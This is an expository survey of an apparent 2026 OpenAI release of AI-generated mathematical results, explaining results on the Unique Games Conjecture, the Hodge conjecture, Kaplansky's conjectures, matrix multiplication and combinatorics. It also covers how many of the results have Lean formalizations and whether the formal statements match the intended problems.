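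Family 006 also proves Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture that the ranks of a curve's twists average 1/2. Number theorists usually expect half the twists to have rank 0 and half to have rank 1, with the proportion of higher rank tending to zero.

The theorem in family 002 can also apply to a single curve. It uses the Selmer group, which is easier to compute than the rank and gives an upper limit for it. If that limit, the Selmer corank, is 0 or 1 at some prime, then the rank equals the corank and the exact formula holds. Earlier theorems of this type excluded some difficult curves and primes, but this one excludes none.

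The Millennium problem remains open. The rank is never greater than the Selmer corank, so the theorem's condition excludes every curve with rank 2 or more. Such curves are rare among the twists, but the Millennium problem covers every elliptic curve.

Neither family has a Lean formalization. Xie traces the result to a chain of three OpenAI manuscripts and a 2025 preprint by Smith. The main manuscript states an intermediate divisibility result due to Kato for more primes than Xie found in the published versions. Xie considers this a principal step to check.

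### How well fractions approximate π (family 017)

For any irrational number, infinitely many fractions *p*/*q* approximate it with an error below 1/*q*<sup>2</sup>. The question is whether infinitely many fractions approximate π with an error below 1/*q*<sup>*k*</sup> for some *k* greater than 2. The fraction 355/113 has an error of about 1/113<sup>3.2</sup>. Until the release, mathematicians could rule out infinitely many such fractions only for *k* above about 7.1.

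Family 017 proves that for any exponent *m* above 2, even 2.0001, only finitely many fractions *p*/*q* are within 1/*q*^*m* of π. For *m* = 2.0001, 355/113 is one of them. Almost every other number has the same property. The proof doesn't show how large *q* must be before there are no more such fractions. The family has a Lean formalization.

The theorem also settles the well-known question of whether the Flint Hills series has a finite sum. Its *n*th term is 1/(*n*<sup>3</sup> sin<sup>2</sup> *n*), which becomes large when *n* is very close to a multiple of π. Because 355/113 is so close to π, the 355th term is about 24.6, while most of the terms around it are tiny. Nobody had been able to rule out infinitely many more jumps like this. Family 017 limits how close *n* can come to a multiple of π, which is enough to make the sum finite.

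### The Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties (family 032)

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex numbers. Topologists describe such a shape by classes that record its holes in each dimension. Each smaller shape cut out of it by further polynomial equations produces a class of a special form. According to the conjecture, every class of this form is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes produced by smaller shapes.

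Family 032 proves the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties. Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional versions of elliptic curves, and those with CM (complex multiplication) have as many symmetries as possible. A one-dimensional example is *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*, because replacing *x* with −*x* and *y* with *iy* gives the same curve. The conjecture, which is a prize problem, is still open for most shapes, which have much less symmetry.

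The result has a large consequence in arithmetic because James Milne proved in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties would imply Tate's conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields, not just the very symmetric ones. Tate's conjecture is the counterpart of the Hodge conjecture for other number systems, including finite ones. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026), a specialist paper from November, lists the many partial results obtained over four decades and credits the 2026 Hodge result with the general case.

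This result, like the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it is weaker evidence of what the model can do with one prompt and a few hours of computing.

The manuscript has no Lean formalization, and its source text is about 3,900 lines long. The proof first reduces every class to combinations of one basic type, then finds surfaces that produce this type. Xie identifies a continuity argument in the second part as a central step to check. The manuscript doesn't cite the withdrawn paper on eight-dimensional varieties.

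### Three results from group theory and topology

**Kaplansky's conjectures (families 196 and 197).** In ordinary arithmetic, a product is zero only if one of the factors is zero. This can fail in a group algebra, which consists of sums of group elements that you multiply term by term. For example, if a group element *g* other than 1 satisfies *g*<sup>2</sup> = 1, then (1 − *g*)(1 + *g*) = 0, although neither factor is zero. Kaplansky conjectured that nonzero elements never multiply to zero in the group algebra of a torsion-free group, where 1 is the only element with a positive power equal to 1.

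Family 196 gives a counterexample to the conjecture with coefficients modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The proof constructs two sums whose product contains every group element an even number of times, so all the terms cancel. The group has 8,258 generators, and its construction uses a random network whose number of nodes has about 130,000 digits, so nobody could write the example out in full. The conjecture is still open for coefficients such as the complex numbers, because the cancellation depends on working modulo 2.

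In family 197, two elements satisfy *ab* = 1 but *ba* ≠ 1. A theorem by Elek and Szabó implies that the underlying group is not sofic, meaning permutations of finite sets can't approximate it arbitrarily well. Finding a non-sofic group had been a major open problem in its own right. Both counterexamples have Lean formalizations, but the one for family 197 doesn't include the statement about sofic groups.

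**Thompson's group *F* (family 248).** Each element of this group stretches the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, and its graph is a chain of straight pieces whose slopes are powers of two, with breaks at fractions such as 3/8. In 1979 Ross Geoghegan asked whether *F* is amenable. A group is amenable if you can give every subset a share between 0 and 1 so that the whole group has share 1, the shares of subsets that don't overlap add up, and multiplying a subset by a group element leaves its share unchanged. The whole numbers under addition are amenable, and the even numbers have a share of 1/2.

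*F* was a difficult case because it doesn't contain a free group on two generators, the kind of subgroup that usually makes a group non-amenable. The answer in family 248 is that *F* is not amenable, and the proof is only five pages long.

The proof assigns every element of *F* a "color", a point in an infinite-dimensional ball. Any continuous map from a finite-dimensional ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is, but this fails in infinitely many dimensions. In 1983 Benyamini and Sternfeld found a map from an infinite-dimensional ball to itself that moves every point by at least some minimum distance, without stretching distances by more than a fixed factor. The proof defines each color by averaging the colors of several smaller pieces and then applying such a map. If *F* were amenable, the averages before and after this step would almost agree, so the map would move some point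 by less than the minimum distance, which is impossible.

The family has a Lean formalization that defines *F* from scratch. The short proof and the formalization make this one of the easier results in the release to trust.

**The Hilbert–Smith conjecture (family 304).** A manifold is a space, such as the surface of a ball, that looks like flat space when you zoom in. Its familiar continuous symmetries, such as rotations, form Lie groups, which are smooth spaces themselves. The conjecture states that any locally compact group of symmetries of a connected manifold is a Lie group.

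Mathematicians had reduced the problem to one kind of possible exception, the *p*-adic integers. You can picture this group as an odometer with infinitely many wheels, each with *p* digits. Advancing the odometer *p* times returns the first wheel to its starting position, advancing it *p*<sup>2</sup> times returns the first two, and so on. The remaining question was whether a manifold could have symmetries that combine in this way. In 2013, John Pardon proved that three-dimensional manifolds cannot.

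Family 304 excludes them in every dimension. The proof attaches a number to a sphere and shows that an odometer of symmetries would divide that number into *p*<sup>*k*</sup> equal parts for every *k*. It also shows that each part must be a fraction whose denominator is within a limit that doesn't depend on the symmetries. These can't both be true for large enough *k*.

Family 304 has no Lean formalization. Xie classifies its method as new, and it doesn't use the standard tools from earlier work on the problem, so specialists have few familiar steps to compare it with. Xie lists several points that need closer examination, including whether some operations in the proof still work for infinite sums. Until specialists have examined these points, the family is less certain than the results on Thompson's group and the zero-divisor conjecture.

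## Theoretical computer science and combinatorics

Theoretical computer science has 40 families in the October release and combinatorics has 37, together about a fifth of the total. Their most prominent results have been checked by computer more thoroughly than those in number theory. Xie surveyed eight families in these two fields and lists Lean files for all of them, although the files Xie first found for family 159 covered only a companion result. Six of the nine families Xie surveyed in number theory and arithmetic geometry had no Lean proof. Xie did not survey families 108, 109, 138, 160, 161 and 180, also discussed below. It is worth checking the *OpenAI Math Collection* for a Lean badge before relying on any of those six.

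### The Unique Games Conjecture (family 102)

A unique game is a puzzle on a network. You give each node a label from a fixed set, and each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

Take three nodes A, B and C with the labels 0, 1 and 2, where counting wraps around so that 2 + 1 = 0. The rules are:

- B = A + 1
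- C = B + 1
- C = A + 1

If B = A + 1 and C = B + 1, then C = A + 2, which contradicts C = A + 1. No labeling satisfies all three rules, so the best possible score is two out of three.

It's easy to check whether all the rules of a unique game can hold at once. Choosing a label for A determines the labels of all the other nodes, so here you only need to try three. This method doesn't work if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, because you don't know which ones, and following one bad rule gives wrong labels to the nodes beyond it.

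Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that such games are hard even for someone who would accept a very poor score. The theorem in family 102 states this in terms of 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Choose any two numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, however small. There is then a fixed set of labels and a polynomial-time procedure that turns every 3-SAT problem into a unique game with these properties:

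- **Completeness:** if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, some labeling satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules.
- **Soundness:** if it has no solution, no labeling satisfies more than a share δ.

With ε = δ = 0.01, a fast algorithm that could tell a game with a best score of 99% from one with a best score of 1% would also solve 3-SAT, so P would equal NP. A game needs at least 100 labels to have a best score as low as 1%, because choosing among *k* labels at random satisfies one rule in *k* on average.

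#### From one half to almost one

The best earlier result dates from 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker statement about "2-to-2" games, in which each rule matches pairs of labels with pairs of labels. You can replace each such rule with a one-to-one rule, but an assignment that satisfied nearly all the old rules may then satisfy only about half of the new ones. The 2018 theorem therefore gave the same hardness for unique games, but with completeness about 1/2 instead of 1 − ε.

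Proofs of this kind encode each label as a long, redundant codeword and test it by comparing two positions that differ by a little random noise. The noise should almost never affect a correct codeword but should expose a table of values far from any codeword. According to Xie, OpenAI's manuscript keeps the central theorem from 2018 and replaces the code. The new code has a nonlinear decoder whose output the noise rarely changes, while every sufficiently large family of linear functions detects the noise at least one time in eight. Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018 but couldn't combine them with the rest of the argument.

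The Lean formalization covers the full statement in 475 files. It also proves several major theorems that the argument depends on, including a version of the PCP theorem, the basis of most results on the hardness of approximation.

The games that the procedure produces are enormous. The number of labels and the exponent in the running time grow like towers of powers as the permitted noise shrinks. Xie points out that this is why the theorem is compatible with a subexponential-time algorithm for unique games by Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer. Most computer scientists believed that 3-SAT needs exponential time, an assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. If the games had been only slightly larger than the original 3-SAT problems, the algorithm would have solved 3-SAT in subexponential time, contradicting the hypothesis.

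The hypothesis turned out to be false. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a refutation that OpenAI added to its repository in October, a subexponential 3-SAT algorithm by Anthropic's Claude dated 26 October, and an elementary refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass from November. Family 102 still rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless P = NP, but a proof that a problem is NP-hard is now weaker evidence that it takes exponential time.

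#### What follows for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover

In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the best known fast method for Max-Cut, the task of splitting a network in two across as many links as possible:

1. Give each node an arrow of length 1 in a high-dimensional space, and arrange the arrows so that linked ones point as far apart as possible. More exactly, make the sum of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all links as large as possible, where θ is the angle between the two arrows of a link. This is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve quickly.
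2. Cut the space in half at random through the center, and group the nodes by the side their arrows are on.

The random cut separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/π. Dividing this by the link's contribution to the sum, (1 − cos θ)/2, gives a ratio that is never below about 0.878, its value at about 134 degrees. The sum is at least as large as the best possible cut, so the method's cut is on average at least 87.8% as large as the best one.

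Before the release, the strongest unconditional theorem was Johan Håstad's, which showed that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (94.1%) of the best cut is NP-hard. Nobody could rule out a fast method that guaranteed 90%, although Khot and three colleagues had shown in 2004 how the Unique Games Conjecture would lead to a limit of 87.8%. Family 102 proves this limit without the conjecture, assuming only that P ≠ NP. If the best cut in a network has 1,000 links, the 1995 method finds a cut with at least 878 links on average, and no fast algorithm can guarantee 880.

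Vertex Cover is the problem of finding the fewest nodes that touch every link. A simple method is to pick any link you haven't touched yet, choose both of its ends, and repeat until every link is touched. Every cover contains at least one end of each link you picked, so yours is at most twice as large as the smallest. The 2018 theorem showed that guaranteeing a cover less than about 1.41 times the smallest is NP-hard. Family 102 extends this result to every factor below 2, so the simple method's guarantee is essentially the best possible.

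Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that, if the conjecture is true, a basic semidefinite program gives the best approximation for every constraint satisfaction problem, a large class that includes Max-Cut. This program seems to have been OpenAI's original target. According to Xie, the reasoning summary for family 102 records that the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a prompt about the program's threshold. One of the most famous results in the release therefore came from a prompt about a different problem, so the titles of the families don't reliably show which problems OpenAI posed.

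#### A human proof three weeks earlier

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer, a professor at MIT, heard rumors on 11 September that OpenAI had a proof. He and two graduate students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had recently proved a related theorem but were still writing it up. They posted a 95-page preprint on 14 September, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

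*On the Hardness of $4$-to-$1$ Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) is about games in which up to four labels at one end of a link match a single label at the other. "Perfect completeness" means that the theorem applies even to games in which all the rules can hold at once. A hardness theorem of this kind can't hold for unique games unless P = NP, because trying each label for one node solves any unique game whose rules can all hold at once.

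The theorem has a consequence for coloring the nodes of a network so that linked nodes get different colors. Even when three colors are known to be enough, finding a coloring that uses at most 100 colors, or any other fixed number, is NP-hard. Earlier work had shown this only for up to five colors.

OpenAI's family 106 proves the same coloring theorem, and 机器之心 reports a Lean formalization. Family 105 deals with 2-to-1 games, which give a stronger result than 4-to-1 games. The coloring question therefore already had a public answer when OpenAI released its own, but the Unique Games Conjecture had none.

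#### Reading the proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for many years, read the manuscript on the night of the release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published some of her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". It used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule this out, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out what the noise test guarantees, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced the statement together from claims throughout the paper.

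Moshkovitz didn't identify an error in her messages. She considered the code completely new and unlike those specialists normally use, and she still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His confidence in this one came from the Lean files.

### Memory, multiplication and other limits of computing

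**Random choices with little memory (family 103).** A computer with logarithmic memory can store a few positions in its input but not a copy of the whole input. Random choices seem to help such a computer. For example, it can test whether two places in a huge maze are connected by following a random path and storing only the current position and the number of steps taken. In 2004 Omer Reingold showed how to solve this maze problem in logarithmic memory without random choices. It remained open whether the same is possible for every problem that such a computer can solve with random choices.

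The best previous general method, by William Hoza, needed about (log *n*)<sup>3/2</sup>/√(log log *n*) bits of memory to replace the random choices. Ignoring constants, that is 209 bits for an input of 2<sup>64</sup> symbols, where log *n* is 64. Family 103 shows that a fixed multiple of log *n* is always enough. In the usual notation, this means L = RL = BPL. L is the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve without random choices. RL and BPL allow random choices, with one-sided and two-sided errors respectively.

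The proof reduces the number of random bits to a fixed multiple of log *n*, few enough that a machine can try every combination. It doesn't use a pseudorandom generator, the standard tool for replacing random choices. The Lean formalization covers the equality of the three classes but not the paper's numerical bounds. Aaronson writes that the result was never in serious doubt, although a group of researchers had worked on proving it.

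**Matrix multiplication (family 107).** The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and researchers have since looked for the smallest possible exponent of *n*, called ω. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries. Family 107 lowers the upper bound on ω from 2.371177, the earlier bound that Xie cites, to 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling *n* multiplies the work by 8 with the school method, by about 5.2 with the earlier bound and by about 4.8 with the new one.

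The 13-page proof does not contain a usable algorithm. Strassen had shown that ω depends on a collection of functions, each of which measures the size of multiplication problems in its own way. The proof bounds all of them:

1. Write the value of one of these functions for *n*-by-*n* matrix multiplication as *n*<sup>3*t*</sup>.
2. Compare it with the multiplication of two polynomials that have *a* coefficients each. This takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications of numbers, so a suitably rescaled value for polynomials is at most (2*a* − 1)<sup>1/*t*</sup>.
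3. A new inequality shows that the rescaled value is at least *a*<sup>4/3</sup>.
4. Both bounds can hold for very large *a* only if 1/*t* is at least 4/3. Then 3*t* is at most 9/4.

The theorem is about matrices of complex numbers, and Lean files cover it. Xie considers the inequality in step 3 new, but notes that the general approach follows a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that the manuscript doesn't cite.

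**Integer multiplication (family 109).** David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven showed in 2019 how to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps. Arnold Schönhage and Strassen had conjectured in 1971 that no method could be faster, and many people expected this to hold. Aaronson gives the new method's running time as roughly *n*(log *n*)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup> steps. It would halve the time only when log *n* is around 2 to the power of ten trillion. No computer will ever multiply numbers that long, but the result refutes the 1971 conjecture. In an update on 9 October, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any result in the release, though he expects some of the ideas to lead to one.

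**Subset Sum (family 138).** Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a given target. Trying every selection takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni split the numbers into two halves, listed the 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> possible sums of each half, and looked for a sum in each list that together add up to the target. Until the release, nobody had lowered the exponent *n*/2 for the hardest inputs. Family 138 lowers it to 0.49*n*. Ignoring constants, the new method is twice as fast for 100 numbers and about 1,000 times as fast for 1,000 numbers. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't automatically make this result obsolete, because the usual translation of Subset Sum into 3-SAT needs many more than *n* variables.

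**Two lower bounds (families 108 and 112).** These families prove that a task needs at least a certain amount of work, whereas the results on multiplication and Subset Sum show that computers can do something faster. Family 112 describes a problem with the property that, for every number *A*, every three-layer circuit solving it needs more than 2<sup>*A*√*n*</sup> gates once *n* is large enough. The previous record, from 2005, was 2<sup>1.282√*n*</sup>. Xie has already used a lemma from this proof, which has a Lean formalization, to prove a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

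Family 108 is about the permanent, which is a determinant without the minus signs and much harder to compute. One measure of how much harder is the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix. The earlier lower bound on this size grew like *n*<sup>2</sup>, and the new one grows like *n*<sup>3</sup>. Computer scientists expect the true size to grow faster than any power of *n*.

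### Proofs, counterexamples and bounds in combinatorics

**Barnette's conjecture (family 180).** Start at one corner of a cube and walk along the edges. You can visit all eight corners once each and return to the start. In 1969 David Barnette conjectured that such a tour exists in every network that resembles the cube in four ways:

- You can draw it on a page without crossings.
- Every node has three links.
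- The nodes divide into two groups with no links inside a group.
- You have to remove at least three nodes to break the network apart.

Computer searches had found no exception among small networks, but they could not check all of the infinitely many networks. A broader version of the conjecture, without the condition on the two groups, had already turned out to be false. Peter Tait proposed it in 1884, and people believed it for 62 years, until William Tutte found a network with 46 nodes and no tour.

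Family 180 is a proof of Barnette's conjecture, according to a comment by Jake Boggan that Willison quotes. Boggan had believed for a few days in 2025 that he had solved the problem himself. A proof would settle the question for every network the conjecture covers.

**Sidorenko's conjecture (family 161).** In a large random network with half of all possible links, if four nodes are chosen at random and placed in a circle, the chance that all four links around the circle are present is 1/16. In any other large network with half the possible links, the chance is at least as high, apart from a small error that disappears as the network grows. Alexander Sidorenko conjectured that the same comparison holds for every bipartite pattern, meaning one whose nodes can be divided into two groups so that every link joins a node in one group to a node in the other.

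The restriction to these patterns is necessary. A random network with about half the possible links contains many triangles. But if you divide the nodes into two equal halves and link each node to every node in the other half and to none in its own, the network has about as many links and no triangles.

Mathematicians had proved Sidorenko's conjecture for many patterns, including trees and cycles of even length, but Family 161 shows that it fails for at least one. It also refutes the forcing conjecture, a stronger statement about when a network must resemble a random one. The new question is which patterns satisfy Sidorenko's conjecture, and it is probably harder.

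**Borsuk's conjecture (family 156).** Karol Borsuk's 1933 conjecture says that every bounded shape in *n*-dimensional space can be divided into at most *n* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. The lowest-dimensional earlier counterexample that Xie cites is in dimension 64. The release gives one in dimension nine, whose points correspond to the lines through the center of four-dimensional space. Each line is represented by a symmetric 4-by-4 grid of numbers. Symmetry leaves ten entries to choose, and an equation relating them reduces the dimension to nine.

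In this representation, two lines are farthest apart when they are perpendicular. A piece has a smaller diameter only if it contains no perpendicular lines and no pairs of lines arbitrarily close to perpendicular. The proof shows that at least 11 such pieces are needed, one more than Borsuk's ten. It first uses topology to show that a division into ten pieces would have to follow a rigid pattern, then rules out that pattern case by case. The Lean version has 145 machine-generated files for these cases.

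The conjecture is true in up to three dimensions, still open in dimensions four to eight, and false from nine upward. Adding points to the nine-dimensional counterexample extends it to higher dimensions. This set is infinite, so the result does not provide a finite counterexample in dimension nine.

**Hadwiger's conjecture (family 157).** Suppose it takes at least *k* colors to color a network's nodes so that linked nodes have different colors. Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that you can shrink the network to *k* nodes that are all linked to each other by deleting parts of it and merging linked nodes. Mathematicians had proved this for *k* up to six, and the *k* = 5 case is equivalent to the four-color theorem for maps.

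Family 157 shows that some networks with *m* nodes need at least 0.5*m* colors but can't be shrunk to more than 0.347*m* mutually linked nodes. Nobody can draw one of these networks, because the proof shows that a random construction succeeds with positive probability, and the numbers it uses are so large that *m* has at least 300 billion digits. The result establishes only that an exception exists somewhere above six colors, whereas the Borsuk counterexample is a shape you can study and try to simplify. The family has a Lean formalization, which matters more than usual because nobody can test the example directly.

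On 28 September, eight days before the release, the human mathematicians Illingworth and Steiner refuted a stronger variant of the conjecture using networks of the same general type, but their example doesn't refute the original.

**Coloring the plane (family 158).** This family contains a proof that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors. Like the result on Barnette's conjecture, the proof covers infinitely many cases, but it only raises the lower bound on the number of colors needed from five to six.

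De Grey's 2018 proof used a network of 1,581 points that a computer could check. Colors can be so scattered that they have no well-defined area, which blocks most arguments based on averages. OpenAI's proof therefore first shows that if any valid coloring with *k* colors exists, there is also one in which every color has a well-defined area and almost no pairs of points at distance 1 share a color. It then shows that no such coloring exists with five colors.

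This first step is probably the more important one. Since the 1980s, researchers had treated the scattered and the well-behaved colorings as two problems that might have different answers, and this step shows that they are the same problem. An older theorem also implies that some finite set of points needs six colors, but the proof doesn't produce such a set. The Lean version has about 24,500 lines and proves the statement without restrictions on the colors.

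**Van der Waerden numbers (family 160).** If you color the numbers from 1 to 8 red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue, no three evenly spaced numbers have the same color. No coloring of the numbers from 1 to 9 with two colors avoids this, so the van der Waerden number for two colors and three terms is 9. With two colors, it is 35 for four terms and 178 for five.

Let *W*(*k*) be this number for *k* terms. The known lower bounds grew roughly like 2<sup>*k*</sup>, and the best upper bound, by Timothy Gowers, is a tower of powers. Erdős asked for a proof that *W*(*k*) grows faster than every exponential function, including 10<sup>*k*</sup> and 1,000<sup>*k*</sup>. The title of the family, "Superexponential van der Waerden numbers", indicates that it contains such a proof, though the true growth rate remains unknown.

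Whether a result is a proof or a counterexample doesn't tell you how much of the original problem it solves. The counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture and the proof about Barnette's networks settle the original claims, but the counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture and the proof about five colors only improve bounds.

### Why these fields supply so many problems

If the 372 families were spread evenly over 17 fields, each field would have about 22. Computer science has nearly twice that many, and combinatorics has about 1.7 times as many. The model may have been better at these two fields. Three other explanations are plausible, though some have more evidence than others.

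A problem that can be stated in one sentence is easy to collect and to put in a prompt. The five-color theorem takes one line to state in Lean: no function from the plane to five colors always gives points at distance 1 different colors. Quanta Magazine describes the unit distance problem, an earlier AI success, as both easy to explain and deep. Aaronson saw the release as a shock for everyone who cares about solving "crisply-stated problems".

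The short statements of combinatorics problems probably explain why AI developers began with that field better than they explain the October counts. Algebraic and complex geometry has 36 families, one fewer than combinatorics, even though its problems often take pages of definitions. The Unique Games Conjecture, in theoretical computer science, isn't short either once you define all its terms.

In these fields it is usually clear what would count as progress. About half of the 40 computer science titles contain a growth rate, a factor or a numerical limit, as in "A factor-two approximation for shortest common superstring". Only two contain the word "conjecture", compared with 12 of the 37 in combinatorics. Much of theoretical computer science is about closing gaps between the best known method and the best proven limit on any method. A problem stays open until the two meet, and any improvement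 counts as a result, even one as small as the saving in integer multiplication.

Such gaps can supply problems for decades. In an example Aaronson gives from quantum computing, researchers knew in 1998 that an exponent was between 2 and 6, and had recently narrowed the range to between 3 and 4. The release settles it at 4. The Lean coverage in Xie's survey also supports this explanation, since definite statements are easier to formalize, but the evidence is weak. Xie chose only famous problems, and many theorems in number theory have equally definite statements but rely on more background that nobody has yet written in Lean.

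Combinatorics has a long public list of open problems, Bloom's website of Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, people and AI systems had solved about 380 of its roughly 1,000 problems by September 2025, and they solved about 50 more within a few weeks in early 2026. Computer science has had a comparable list only since 2026. These lists clearly influenced the earlier successes, but the October release has far fewer recognizable Erdős problems. The Unique Games Conjecture, the only problem in these fields whose origin is documented, began with a different question.

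## What counts as solved, and how much has been checked

Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, 63% of the 372 families fully solve a problem and another 27% solve a special case. The rest make some other kind of progress, such as improving a bound.

| Degree of solution | Share | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 63% | about 234 |
| Special case | 27% | about 100 |
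| Other progress | 10% | about 37 |

Rounding could change each number by about two. The more important limitations are that the shares are based on OpenAI's claims about its own results and that some results fit more than one row.

Family 143, on Hilbert's sixteenth problem, is hard to classify as solved or unsolved. A pair of polynomial equations can describe how a point moves around the plane. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the point can follow, with no other such loop right next to it. In 1900 Hilbert asked for the largest number of limit cycles that polynomials of a given degree can produce, and how the loops can be arranged. According to Xie, the family proves that the largest number is finite for every degree but gives no way to calculate a bound. Nobody had proved finiteness even for degree two, and many specialists would call it the real problem, but Hilbert's own question about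 the number of loops is still open.

Family 007 proves a special case of one conjecture and fully settles a narrower one. Each whole number is given a plus sign if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and a minus sign if it has an odd number. Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that these signs behave like independent coin flips, so that the signs at *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 5, for example, show no correlation in the long run. Family 007 proves this for two numbers at a time. Terence Tao had proved the two-number case in 2015, but only for a weighted average in which large numbers count for less. The new proof removes the weights. Patterns of three or more numbers remain open, but number theorists had long treated the two-number case as a problem of its own.

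### Counterexamples

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 families, or 21%. 机器之心 did what it calls a rough search of the abstracts for words meaning "disproof" and "counterexample", and found about 50 refutations, or 13%.

A search like this misses refutations that are worded differently, since an abstract can state that a conjecture fails or is false, or describe an object that the conjecture rules out. The title of family 156 is "Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine", and family 109 refutes Schönhage and Strassen's conjecture by giving a faster way to multiply. The search could also pick up an abstract that mentions somebody else's counterexample, so the 50 are not necessarily a subset of the 78.

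Even 78 may be too low a count of disproved conjectures, because Leech and colleagues contrast counterexamples with "general" proofs and allow that a general proof can also disprove something. 机器之心 found more disproofs than proofs in algebra and operator algebras, where three of Kaplansky's conjectures were disproved, and mostly proofs in other fields.

### How many results have a Lean proof

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 719 top-line results in the catalogue on 7 October, or about 300, have a complete Lean proof. 机器之心 counted families instead and found Lean proofs for about 60% of them, or roughly 223.

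Both figures can be right because one counts families and the other counts results. Suppose one family has a single manuscript, which is formalized, and another has three, of which one is formalized. Both families have a Lean proof, so the share of families is 100%. Only two of the four top-line results have one, so the share of results is 50%. In the October release, 300 formalized results in 223 families would average 1.3 per family, while the average family has 1.9 manuscripts.

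The count by family can also include families whose main theorem has no Lean proof. Family 376, on computation in fluid flows, has nine manuscripts. Xie found Lean proofs of supporting lemmas for four of them but none for the main result. Family 263 is about the ionization conjecture, which limits how many extra electrons an atom can hold, however large its nucleus. Two companion results have 607 and 428 Lean files, but the conjecture itself has none.

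Xie surveyed 38 prominent families. In the original tally, 19 of them (50%) had a Lean proof of the headline result, and another five had one only for a companion result or supporting lemmas. Including those five raises the share to 24 families, or 63%, which is close to 机器之心's figure. The match is partly luck, since Xie chose famous problems.

The answer also depends on where you look in the repository. Families 017, 221, 287 and 297 have Lean proofs that OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations leaves out. Xie's tally reflects the repository on 11 October. After compiling it, Xie found a Lean development for the headline result of family 159 and documentation reporting one for family 007. Adding both would raise the tally from 19 to 21, or 55% of the survey. Xie's count is the latest, but it covers only a tenth of the release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), published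 in November, describes about half of the manuscripts as unverified at release.

These shares don't determine how many problem families are both fully solved and formalized. If OpenAI fully solved 234 families and 223 families have some Lean proof, then between 85 and 223 families are in both groups. The overlap would be about 140 if fully solved families were as likely as others to have a Lean proof.

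### What the checker establishes

A referee usually trusts the theorems that a paper cites. Lean's checker accepts a cited theorem only if somebody has proved it in Lean or the author explicitly adds it as an axiom. A complete formalization therefore covers both the new argument and the older results it depends on. This is why the files for the Unique Games Conjecture include new Lean proofs of two major theorems from the literature.

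Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which the checker reports. The word appears in OpenAI's repository, but it doesn't always mean that a proof is incomplete. Xie explains that OpenAI puts the target theorem in a "challenge" file, often with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the actual proof in a separate "solution" file. A third file links the two. For the general version of Mahler's conjecture, for example, the challenge and the finished theorem are in different places, so someone who opened only the challenge could easily conclude that OpenAI had not proved it.

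Once the checker accepts the solution, the formal theorem is proved, even if the accompanying paper is unreadable or no one understands the argument. Someone still has to compare the formal theorem with the problem mathematicians meant to pose, because the checker cannot determine whether they match.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an easy case, because a number theorist who knows a little Lean can read its nine-line formal statement in a few minutes. Leech and colleagues note that someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check of the proof.

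Family 103, on computers with very little memory, is harder. Its theorem is that three classes of problems, L, RL and BPL, are the same. Stating this in Lean requires describing a type of computer called a multi-tape Turing machine and specifying how it uses memory, randomness and time. If the definition of RL left out only the requirement that the machine finish in polynomial time, the machine could keep trying random routes through a maze of one-way passages until one worked. It could then solve every problem in a class called NL, and the theorem would become a much stronger claim that the paper does not make.

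The Lean files for family 103 also have obfuscated names, so a reader can't tell what a definition means from its name. Xie nevertheless judged the statement faithful.

Sometimes a conjecture is false as originally worded. Family 007 includes a result on Elliott's conjecture, a broader conjecture related to Chowla's. Elliott's original version is false for technical reasons, and number theorists now work with a corrected one. A Lean statement that copied the original wording would be unprovable.

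Formal statements can also contain mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project to state in Lean the main theorems of papers from that journal. The project included an AI audit of the statements.

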